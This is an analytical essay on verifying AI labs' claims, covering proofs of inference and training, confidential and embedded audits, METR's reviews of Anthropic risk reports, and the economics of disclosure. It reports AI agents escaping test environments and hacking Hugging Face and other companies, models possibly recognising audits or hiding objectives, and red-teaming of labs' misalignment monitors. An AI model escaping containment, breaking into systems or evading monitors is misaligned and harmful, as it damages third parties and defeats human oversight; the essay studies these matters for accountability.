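A user needs the full input to check a proof, so a provider that uses hidden instructions would have to reveal them or extend the system to conceal them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve. Anthropic describes it as intermediate progress.

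### Proving a random sample of responses

A provider doesn't have to prove every response. Suppose it secretly sends 1% of its traffic to a cheaper model. If a customer picks 300 responses at random and demands proofs, the chance that at least one comes from the substitute is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951,

or about 95%. The result barely depends on whether the provider handles a hundred thousand requests or a billion. Raising the chance to 99% takes 459 proofs, and catching a provider that substitutes only 0.1% of responses takes about 3,000 proofs for the same 95%.

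The calculation holds only if the provider can't tell which responses the customer will pick, so the provider should commit to a log of all its responses before the customer draws the sample. A missing proof has to count as a failure, or the provider could blame a computer fault whenever the sample included a substituted response. Honest responses also have to pass reliably. If rounding made 0.5% of them fail, a sample of 300 would contain an average of 1.5 failures from an honest provider and about 4.5 from the cheating one, and a customer could easily confuse the two.

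An average over all traffic can also hide a targeted substitution. If one customer accounts for a hundred-thousandth of the traffic and always gets the cheap model, a sample of 300 responses from all traffic has only a 0.3% chance of including any of hers. To detect the substitution, she needs to sample her own responses.

The compute required depends on what "70 to 95 times" is measured against. Constantin describes the baseline as the GPU time of running the model normally, but 孙 specifies the GPU time of prefill, the stage in which a model reads a text in one pass. The researchers measured this for the same requests by running Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Writing a reply usually takes much more time per token than prefill because the model has to produce the tokens one after another.

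Proving 1% of traffic would therefore add 72% to 94% of the GPU time needed to prefill all the traffic. For a service with one- or two-word replies, such as a spam filter, this would nearly double the bill. If serving a typical request took five times as long as prefilling the same text, the bill would rise by 14% to 19%.

The absolute overhead is small, at least for short requests to Maverick. Proving 1% of a million requests at 9.3 seconds each would take one H100 about 26 hours, or roughly $77 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The 300 proofs of the spot check would take 46 minutes. The customer would download 5.6 gigabytes and need up to 85 minutes to check everything, less if she checked proofs in parallel. A few hundred proofs a day are therefore affordable even at the present overhead, and the limits on length and decoding are more serious obstacles.

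### Proofs about training

A proof of inference covers only the running of a finished model, not how the lab made it. Researchers have worked on proofs of training since at least 2021, when Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed *Proof-of-Learning*. In that scheme, the verifier reruns selected training steps from the developer's saved records, so it needs access to the weights and the data. Within about a year, other researchers had found ways to forge such records with less computing than honest training would need.

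Zero-knowledge versions followed, but for tiny models. In 2024 Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *zkLoRA* made the problem smaller by covering only fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) with a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) aimed to prove a different claim, that a model was trained on a reliable dataset. This matters in sectors such as healthcare that restrict the data developers may use.

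No such method is ready for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the obstacles can be overcome, but acknowledge that rules based on training computation still depend on companies' own reports. At the price Vergnes paid, a training run at the EU's threshold would cost about $6.6 million. If proving training cost 72 times as much as doing it, the proof would cost roughly $475 million. The real multiple could be higher, since training involves more kinds of computation than prefill does. A lab could instead prove a random sample of stretches of the run, as an auditor would rerun them, which would cut the cost to a few per cent of that figure.

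### True proofs of the wrong thing

Even a flawless proof covers only the stated claim. A lab could prove that version 2.1 gave every recorded answer to the 400 questions about Virus X, but the questions could still be too easy or badly chosen. A proof that a particular model wrote a reply also doesn't show that the reply is true.

The committed data may also be false. A lab could remove every pirated book from its list of training data, hash the shortened list and publish the hash. The hash would always match the shortened list, so checking it would not reveal the missing books. A proof of training would reveal them if it covered the whole run, because the real weights came from the longer list. It would not reveal that the lab had bought its "expert-written" answers from amateurs, because false labels can be hashed too.

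A negative is the hardest thing to prove. Anthropic suggests that a company could use FlashProve to prove that a named model searched a piece of software for flaws for at least a million tokens and found none. This would be useful evidence of effort, but it would not show that another model, or the same one on another day, had also failed to find any.

The same gap affects plans to pause or slow AI development by checking that companies use their chips only to run approved models. Proofs of inference can show that the declared work took place, but not that the company trained nothing else. With each chip running at the 10^15 operations a second assumed earlier, 10,000 undeclared chips could pass the EU's threshold in under 12 days. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) therefore treats measures to account for undeclared computation as part of any such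 scheme and warns against relying on inference checks alone.

Some of these measures are physical. Sensors that record a data centre's power use show roughly what its chips are doing, without revealing the weights. Mauricio Baker of RAND has proposed challenging a chip to prove what is in its memory, or that it has erased the memory, leaving no room for a hidden program. Both methods need access to the chips or the building, so they can't find a data centre that nobody has declared. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, surveys the tools in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) and considers them unready for use. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

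## Confidential audits and who controls their publication

Cryptographic proofs can't verify some claims, such as that a company's staff act on warnings from its monitoring systems. An auditor has to read the company's records and question its employees, and the company will usually allow this only under a confidentiality agreement. In a confidential audit, the public relies on the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

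Companies have long had their accounts audited confidentially. Few shareholders ever see a bank's loan files, so they rely on an accounting firm that has seen them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for similar audits of AI companies. They argue that publishing more material can't replace audits, because many details about safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

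The public has to trust an auditor far more than a reader of a Lean proof has to trust the mathematician. The auditor may be careless or biased, or may have seen only what the company wanted to show. Companies also have a lot of influence over who audits them. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

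### What each kind of access can test

With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model queries and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. Checking most claims about what the company did requires access to the lab's staff or records, which neither provides.

| Claim | Queries only (black-box) | Weights and internal activity (white-box) | Staff and records |
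|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help with weapons | Good test | Also shows whether retraining removes the refusals | Show what the lab's own tests found |
| The model has no hidden objective | Weak test, since the model may recognise the audit | Better, but not conclusive | Show what the training rewarded |
| The lab's monitor catches misbehaving agents | No test | No test | Auditor can attack the monitor and read its alerts |
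| The lab published every run of a benchmark | No test | No test | Logs can reveal missing runs |
| The lab fixed a flaw as soon as it learned of it | Shows only whether the flaw is still there | Shows only whether the flaw is still there | Show when the lab knew and what it did |

The monitors in the third row watch the labs' own agents, so customers' queries would not reveal much about them. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for spotting misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same with part of Anthropic's monitoring in the spring, with a similar result. A published detection rate would have shown outsiders less, because each lab's own test would have covered only attacks the lab had thought of.

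For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers from key employees. Existing documents are usually the best of these sources, especially if their authors didn't expect an auditor to read them. An employee answering a question knows why the auditor is asking, and may misremember or want to protect the company. But auditors often learn from interviews which documents to ask for.

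Deeper access also makes the auditor a more attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for querying public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. An auditor that held a lab's unreleased weights would have something far more valuable to steal, which is one reason for labs to have auditors work on the lab's premises.

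### How much access is enough?

Labs and auditors usually argue about access to the model, but an auditor with little access might make up for it by sending more queries or analysing them better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this trade-off. In each of three simulated audits, they trained a probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and varied three resources. Access ranged from the model's final answer, through its raw scores, to its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation), starting with those nearest the output. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the size of the probe. The most useful resource differed between the tasks:

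- **Fairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 4 to 100 queries. More queries and a larger probe helped more than access did.
- **Manipulation.** The probe had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most.
- **Lies.** The probe judged whether a reply from one of four large language models was a lie. The first hidden layer that it could see made the main difference. More queries and a larger probe helped modestly.

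The fairness result makes sense because the auditor's main problem there is sampling error, and more queries reduce that error much more than looking inside the model does. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. An auditor who submits 50 applications from each group will estimate the 15-point gap with a standard error of about ten points. With 2,500 from each group, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

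More queries do not help much if the answers are false. The lender could answer an application from the second group with the model's decision for a similar applicant from the first. Each answer would look plausible, but the hidden-layer activations would come from the wrong applicant. The layers nearest the input probably help most to detect the substitution because they retain the most detail about the applicant.

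Goyal and colleagues conclude that labs and auditors can sometimes negotiate. If two combinations of resources produce equally accurate audits, a lab that refuses access to hidden layers could offer more queries instead. That would be a fair offer in an audit of the lender's approval rates, but not in an investigation into whether the lender was faking its answers.

The experiments don't establish how much access an auditor needs at OpenAI or Anthropic. The first two tasks used thousands of small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and the fairness classifiers took only five inputs. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, so "compute" here excludes running or retraining a frontier model. The researchers also trained the probes on examples with known answers. They knew which replies were lies, but an auditor looking for deception in a new model usually doesn't. On kinds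 of lies absent from the probes' training, more access did not always help, although a larger probe did. A better probe might do more with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what is achievable.

In an experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, researchers asked auditors to find a hidden objective planted in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. This supports giving auditors deep access to check claims about hidden objectives, which Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests cannot verify. But the experiment doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, and in a real audit nobody knows whether there is an objective to find.

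### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both call a risk low after very different amounts of work. To make the difference visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice as of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about one system. The proposal makes this the baseline for all frontier AI.
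- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it looks at risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and decision-making. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out deception by the company on any point that matters. It isn't feasible yet either.

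Suppose a lab claims that its monitor catches 95% of serious misbehaviour by its internal agents. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might check the lab's arithmetic and try the monitor on examples that the lab supplies. For AAL-2, she might write her own examples, read the records of missed incidents and interview the people who respond to alerts. For AAL-4, she would have to verify that the lab had not shown her a special version of the monitor or deleted the worst incidents. Attestation and append-only logs would help her check this, but their present limits are part of the reason AAL-4 cannot currently be achieved.

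The paper recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, because a model that the lab uses only internally can also cause harm. An audit of July's model may be misleading by September, so the paper also recommends that each report state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when those conditions change. To stop labs from choosing lenient auditors, it proposes standard terms of engagement and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms. An "auditor of auditors", similar to the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work.

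Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they could benefit if their advice became the norm. The levels are still useful because an auditor that applies them must state what it accepted without verification.

### Negotiations over who may publish what

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies wanted embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors working inside a lab with nearly the same access as employees. In response, an open letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, listed conditions for the labs to meet first, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open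 their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). Its sources, two people familiar with the talks, said the labs feared that findings would expose trade secrets and that embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals. The parties had discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

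Both precautions would reduce leaks but make audits worse. An employee who thinks a safety test was rushed may not tell an evaluator while a colleague is in the room. An evaluator who has seen two labs' monitoring systems can tell which is weaker, but this is hard with access to only one. A ban on working at both labs would be less harmful if it covered individuals and not whole organisations, because an organisation such as METR could then send different people to each lab.

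Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication as of 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not fit all of its work. It said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes confidential details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts.

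Anthropic concedes an important part of the story in its reply, because the right to approve a report includes the right to block it. OpenAI's reply is more reassuring, but much depends on what counts as a confidential detail. Another Reuters source said that information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a record of how quickly AI is speeding up a lab's research would help a competitor, but it is also among the best evidence of how soon the lab might build something dangerous.

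Accounts of Reuters' story differ on what existing contracts allow. Stan describes one contract as letting evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes some contracts as forbidding this. Radar Digital's version is more plausible because METR's published reports mention the labs' rights to redact.

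#### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report that METR and Redwood Research published in August 2026 on a serious incident. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only outside investigation, and it consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had agreed in advance on seven questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

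Radar Digital reports that the investigators got access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions and praised OpenAI for providing it. They revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said they left out nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they had marked.

The company's comments can make a report more accurate, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors. But a change of emphasis is harder for readers to notice than a redaction, because it leaves no gap in the text. OpenAI could remove most of the suspicion by letting auditors publish its comments with the final report, with any secrets redacted. The limit on querying the model is more serious, since logs show what the agents did but not whether they would do it again in a slightly different situation.

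### The terms that the labs agreed to

Two days after Reuters' story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks. They can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

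Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors |
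|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Less access; Accenture tests models and safeguards | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Veto | None | Anthropic approves reports by new evaluators | None; they publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Part of Anthropic's approval | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | None reported | Possible while Anthropic reviews a report | OpenAI can request one |
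| Funding | METR raises its own money | Anthropic pays Accenture | Varies; Transluce had done no paid evaluations by 3 November |

METR has the best terms in the table, and Anthropic deserves credit for giving up the veto. But a lab that limits an auditor's scope may not need a veto, because the auditor can't publish a problem it had no chance to find. A fixed scope can still work well for a narrow question, such as whether a monitor detects a particular kind of attack, but not if the auditor finds something alarming just outside that question and has no right to pursue it.

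A lab can reasonably ask to delay a report while it fixes a security flaw, but the contract should limit the delay. If OpenAI could postpone a report until after it had released the model the report covers, customers would get the warning too late to act on it. A 90-day limit, with the auditor free to disclose immediately that the report has been delayed, would give the lab time for most repairs and discourage it from stalling.

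Auditors need skill as well as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Repeatable tests are especially valuable in a confidential audit, because a second auditor can run them and catch the first one's mistakes.

### Money and the AEF-1 standard

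Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture fits these criteria poorly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code.

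An evaluator who writes a harsh report could lose both the evaluation contract and other business with the lab. Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem and would prefer money from a government or a pool that several labs pay into, but says that neither exists yet. A pool would weaken the link between a report and the next payment, but evaluators would still have a reason to please the labs if the labs controlled who received the money.

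The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has an independence standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under Requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is one example. Transluce refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control, and it holds no equity in AI developers. It also bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they, their spouse or a dependent has a significant financial interest. The policy requires Transluce to disclose whether a developer paid for an evaluation, and whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have given Transluce money.

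The policy reveals a conflict of interest. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. Transluce now assesses OpenAI, so much of its money came from people with a stake in OpenAI's main rival. The donors have no editorial control, and there is no evidence that they influence its findings. But large donors can still influence an organisation, because it will want them to give again. Disclosure lets readers take this into account, while capping the share of revenue from any one lab's employees would reduce the conflict itself.

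AEF-1 covers only the evaluator's obligations, and a conflict-of-interest policy doesn't stop a lab from editing an auditor's findings if the contract allows it. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Bills before the US Congress could change that.

### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In the report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe because of misalignment was low, and noted that its previous report had called the risk "very low".

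METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for the verdict matters more than the word "low". Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and all else is equal, the risk rises to 5%. A company whose safety depends on its models' limited capability can go from low to high risk by building a better model, which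 is what frontier developers are trying to do. METR's conclusion was about the models of July, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

Confidential access led METR to think that one of these safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR based this view on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Without those examples, an outsider would have overestimated the monitoring and could not have discovered the mistake.

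This case is a good argument for confidential audits, since without METR the public would have had no hint of the problem, but also against relying on them alone. Readers learned that the missing evidence was unfavourable, but not how unfavourable. A monitor that misses 5% of serious incidents and one that misses 50% might both be "weaker than the public evidence suggests". The case shows that readers shouldn't assume the redacted parts of a report resemble the rest of it, though it doesn't establish that labs mostly redact bad news, and Anthropic may have had sound reasons for leaving out the examples.

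### What METR could publish in November

METR published two more documents on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This finding is awkward for Anthropic, so its publication is decent evidence that the company's lack of a veto over publication has a practical effect.

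METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that the cuts had happened and whether its findings relied on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

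Anthropic's reason is serious, because an account of how a lab sped up its research is close to a set of instructions for doing the same, and publishing it could speed up the race that worries METR. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers most need to see this kind of evidence, because without it they can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

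In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Readers can judge these objections for themselves, but if METR says only that evidence they can't see supports a conclusion, they have to rely on METR's reputation.

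### Should the evidence itself be public?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks the enthusiasm for audits is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise and people agree on how to test it. Financial auditors have accounting rules to work from, but companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to pass.

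For now, Cotra would rather have outsiders produce evidence than verify claims. An outside team would form its own hypotheses, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the team not to lie, but they wouldn't have to rely on its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects three benefits from this "evidence transparency". Labs could copy one another's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public papers and system cards that leave out many practical details. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than lab employees from moving quickly, could join the debate over standards. Outsiders could also judge whether an auditor investigated thoroughly or just had a friendly chat with management, which they may not be able to tell from a verdict alone.

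The third benefit is the most relevant to the arrangements in the table. Labs choose their evaluators, so a lab that wanted an easy audit would look for a sympathetic one. The fees paid to Accenture and the donations to Transluce would be less worrying if readers could check the work. Cotra admits that redactions and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible. The Hugging Face report, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not the investigators' prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as the report's authors can.

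Supporters of confidential audits have a good answer to part of this. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include three of Cotra's colleagues at METR, proposes that auditors set their own measures and criteria rather than only verify the claims a company chooses to make. They could also change the scope of an audit if they discover something unexpected. Where evidence must stay secret, the public would get a redacted report that explains the reasoning, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full version. An auditor can also examine material that no lab would publish under any rule, such as details of how it secures its model weights. A confidential audit of that material is clearly better than no outside scrutiny.

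The answer is less convincing on standards. Cotra wants others to be able to check the judgements an auditor makes when it sets its own criteria in a field without agreed methods, and a regulator with the full report may lack the expertise to do so. In the November assessment, for example, even the people with full access were unsure what the evidence meant. Cotra's approach would have let other scientists examine more of that evidence, but only if Anthropic had agreed to publish it.

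Labs could adopt much of Cotra's position while giving up little. Descriptions of past incidents, the criteria an auditor used and the success rates of attacks on monitors that the lab has since fixed would rarely help a competitor. Training methods are more likely to, so confidential audits will remain the main way to examine them. These audits would be better with two auditors than one. If the two read the same files separately and disagreed, the public would learn how uncertain the verdict was without seeing the files. OpenAI already has four assessors and could try this by giving two of them the same question.

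## Why a lab would disclose without being forced

No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to let in embedded evaluators. Since the 1970s, economists have studied why a company would volunteer information about its products that its customers lack. They start from the idea that a company's silence is informative, because customers can guess the reason for it.

### How silence gives a company away

Suppose firms sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm is silent, buyers pay the average, 0.5, so any firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Once those firms disclose, buyers know the silent ones are between 0 and 0.5 and pay them 0.25. Firms above 0.25 then disclose too, and so on until every firm but the worst has disclosed. Economists call this unravelling.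 *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces the result to W. Kip Viscusi (1978), Sanford Grossman (1981) and Paul Milgrom (1981).

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as an auditor's fee or the sales lost to a rival who learns from what the firm reveals. Call the cost c, and let t be the quality at which a firm does equally well either way. If it discloses, it gets t − c. If it stays silent, buyers pay it the average quality of the silent firms, which lie between 0 and t, so it gets t/2. Therefore

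t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

Firms below 2c stay silent. If c is one half or more, even the best firm gains nothing by disclosing. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, so 40% of firms stay silent and buyers value each of them at 0.2:

| Quality | Payoff from disclosing | Payoff from silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Silence |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Silence |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Either |
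| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Disclosure |

The firm at 0.3 is better than buyers think, but proving it would cost more than the firm would gain. Firms as a group also lose by disclosing, because buyers still pay an average of 0.5 across all firms, while 60% of firms each spend 0.2 to prove their quality.

According to *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), unravelling can still lead to full disclosure when disclosing has a small cost, if the audience makes errors in interpreting what firms disclose.

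### Where AI labs depart from the theory

This works only if buyers are suspicious of silence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company that uses a model to write code gets daily feedback on how well it codes, but may never find out whether the lab left out a bad result from a weapons test.

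The theory also assumes that a firm can prove what it says. Chaudhury found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of the AI claims in one audit. If customers can't tell a well-supported safety claim from an unsupported one, a careful lab gains little by publishing its evidence.

Disclosure costs also differ between labs, and outsiders don't know them. The lab with the best training method has the most to lose by describing it, so its silence may mean it has a valuable secret. Bertomeu and colleagues used companies' earnings forecasts to test a version of the theory in which these costs are hidden and vary. They estimated that the costs were high on average and varied widely. Companies also volunteered a good deal of bad news, which the version with one fixed cost can't explain.

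Many of the people a model could harm are not its customers. A business might pay extra for a model that is less likely to leak its files, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to help somebody attack a stranger.

Finally, a lab may not know the bad news. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some firms have nothing to report, a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass as one of them. A lab can even make sure it has nothing to report by not running a test.

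The incidents of July 2026 illustrate both the theory and this last problem. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that Anthropic then searched its own records and discovered that, months before, its models had hacked three other companies from a test environment that a contractor had put online by mistake. Anthropic disclosed this, and an incident at Meta became public soon afterwards. One lab's disclosure seems to have prompted another's, as the theory predicts, but Anthropic learned of its own incidents only after it searched for them. Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That is more convincing for Anthropic than for OpenAI, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious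 activity itself.

### Who rewards disclosure

Outsiders can make disclosure pay by attaching a reward to it:

| Incentive | Who applies it | What it demands | Evidence that it changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rules | Conferences and journals | Code and data, or a reason for withholding them | Good for academic papers, little for labs' own announcements |
| Millennium Prize | Clay Mathematics Institute | A refereed paper that mathematicians accept | None so far |
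| Public ranking | University researchers | Answers to 100 questions | Some |
| Procurement | Business customers | Assurances about data and risks | Suggestive |
| Insurance | Insurers | An audit as a condition of cover | None yet |
| Investment | Shareholders and funds | An audit before they invest | None yet |
| Subsidised computing | Labs, and potentially governments | Access for outside researchers | None yet |

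#### Conferences and prizes

After the NeurIPS conference introduced its checklist in 2019 and encouraged authors to submit code, its organisers reported that about three-quarters of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before. Some of that rise might have happened anyway. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that three other major conferences later adopted the checklist. The Association for Computing Machinery rewards authors with badges instead, and lets them show proprietary material to reviewers without publishing it.

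But a lab can publish a system card on its own website, where no reviewer can reject it. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to apply stricter rules to the safety claims that labs do submit. Authors would list every safety claim, then either publish the evidence for it or show that evidence to a confidential panel. If they could do neither, they would have to weaken the claim and could not use it to argue that a model was safe to release. The rule is sensible for a conference, but a lab that dislikes it can choose not to submit the paper.

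The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, and its conditions are much stricter. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution normally has to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. The institute does not take direct submissions or consider supplementary material from the author.

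Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed every machine check, but 17 million lines of Lean do not meet these conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute can relax its publication requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, but it is in no hurry. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), released on 4 December, welcomed the proof but held to the principle of "broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The current rules date from 2018 and did not lead Alpöge to release a readable paper with the proof, though they may encourage somebody to write one.

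The rules also affect disputes about credit. The institute considers whether a solution depends crucially on ideas that other people published earlier, and may include those people in the award. That wording does not clearly cover unpublished drafts such as Buckmaster's. Outsiders could not check the institute's reasoning, because it gives no explanations and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years.

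#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known ranking of AI companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Of these, 34 cover inputs such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

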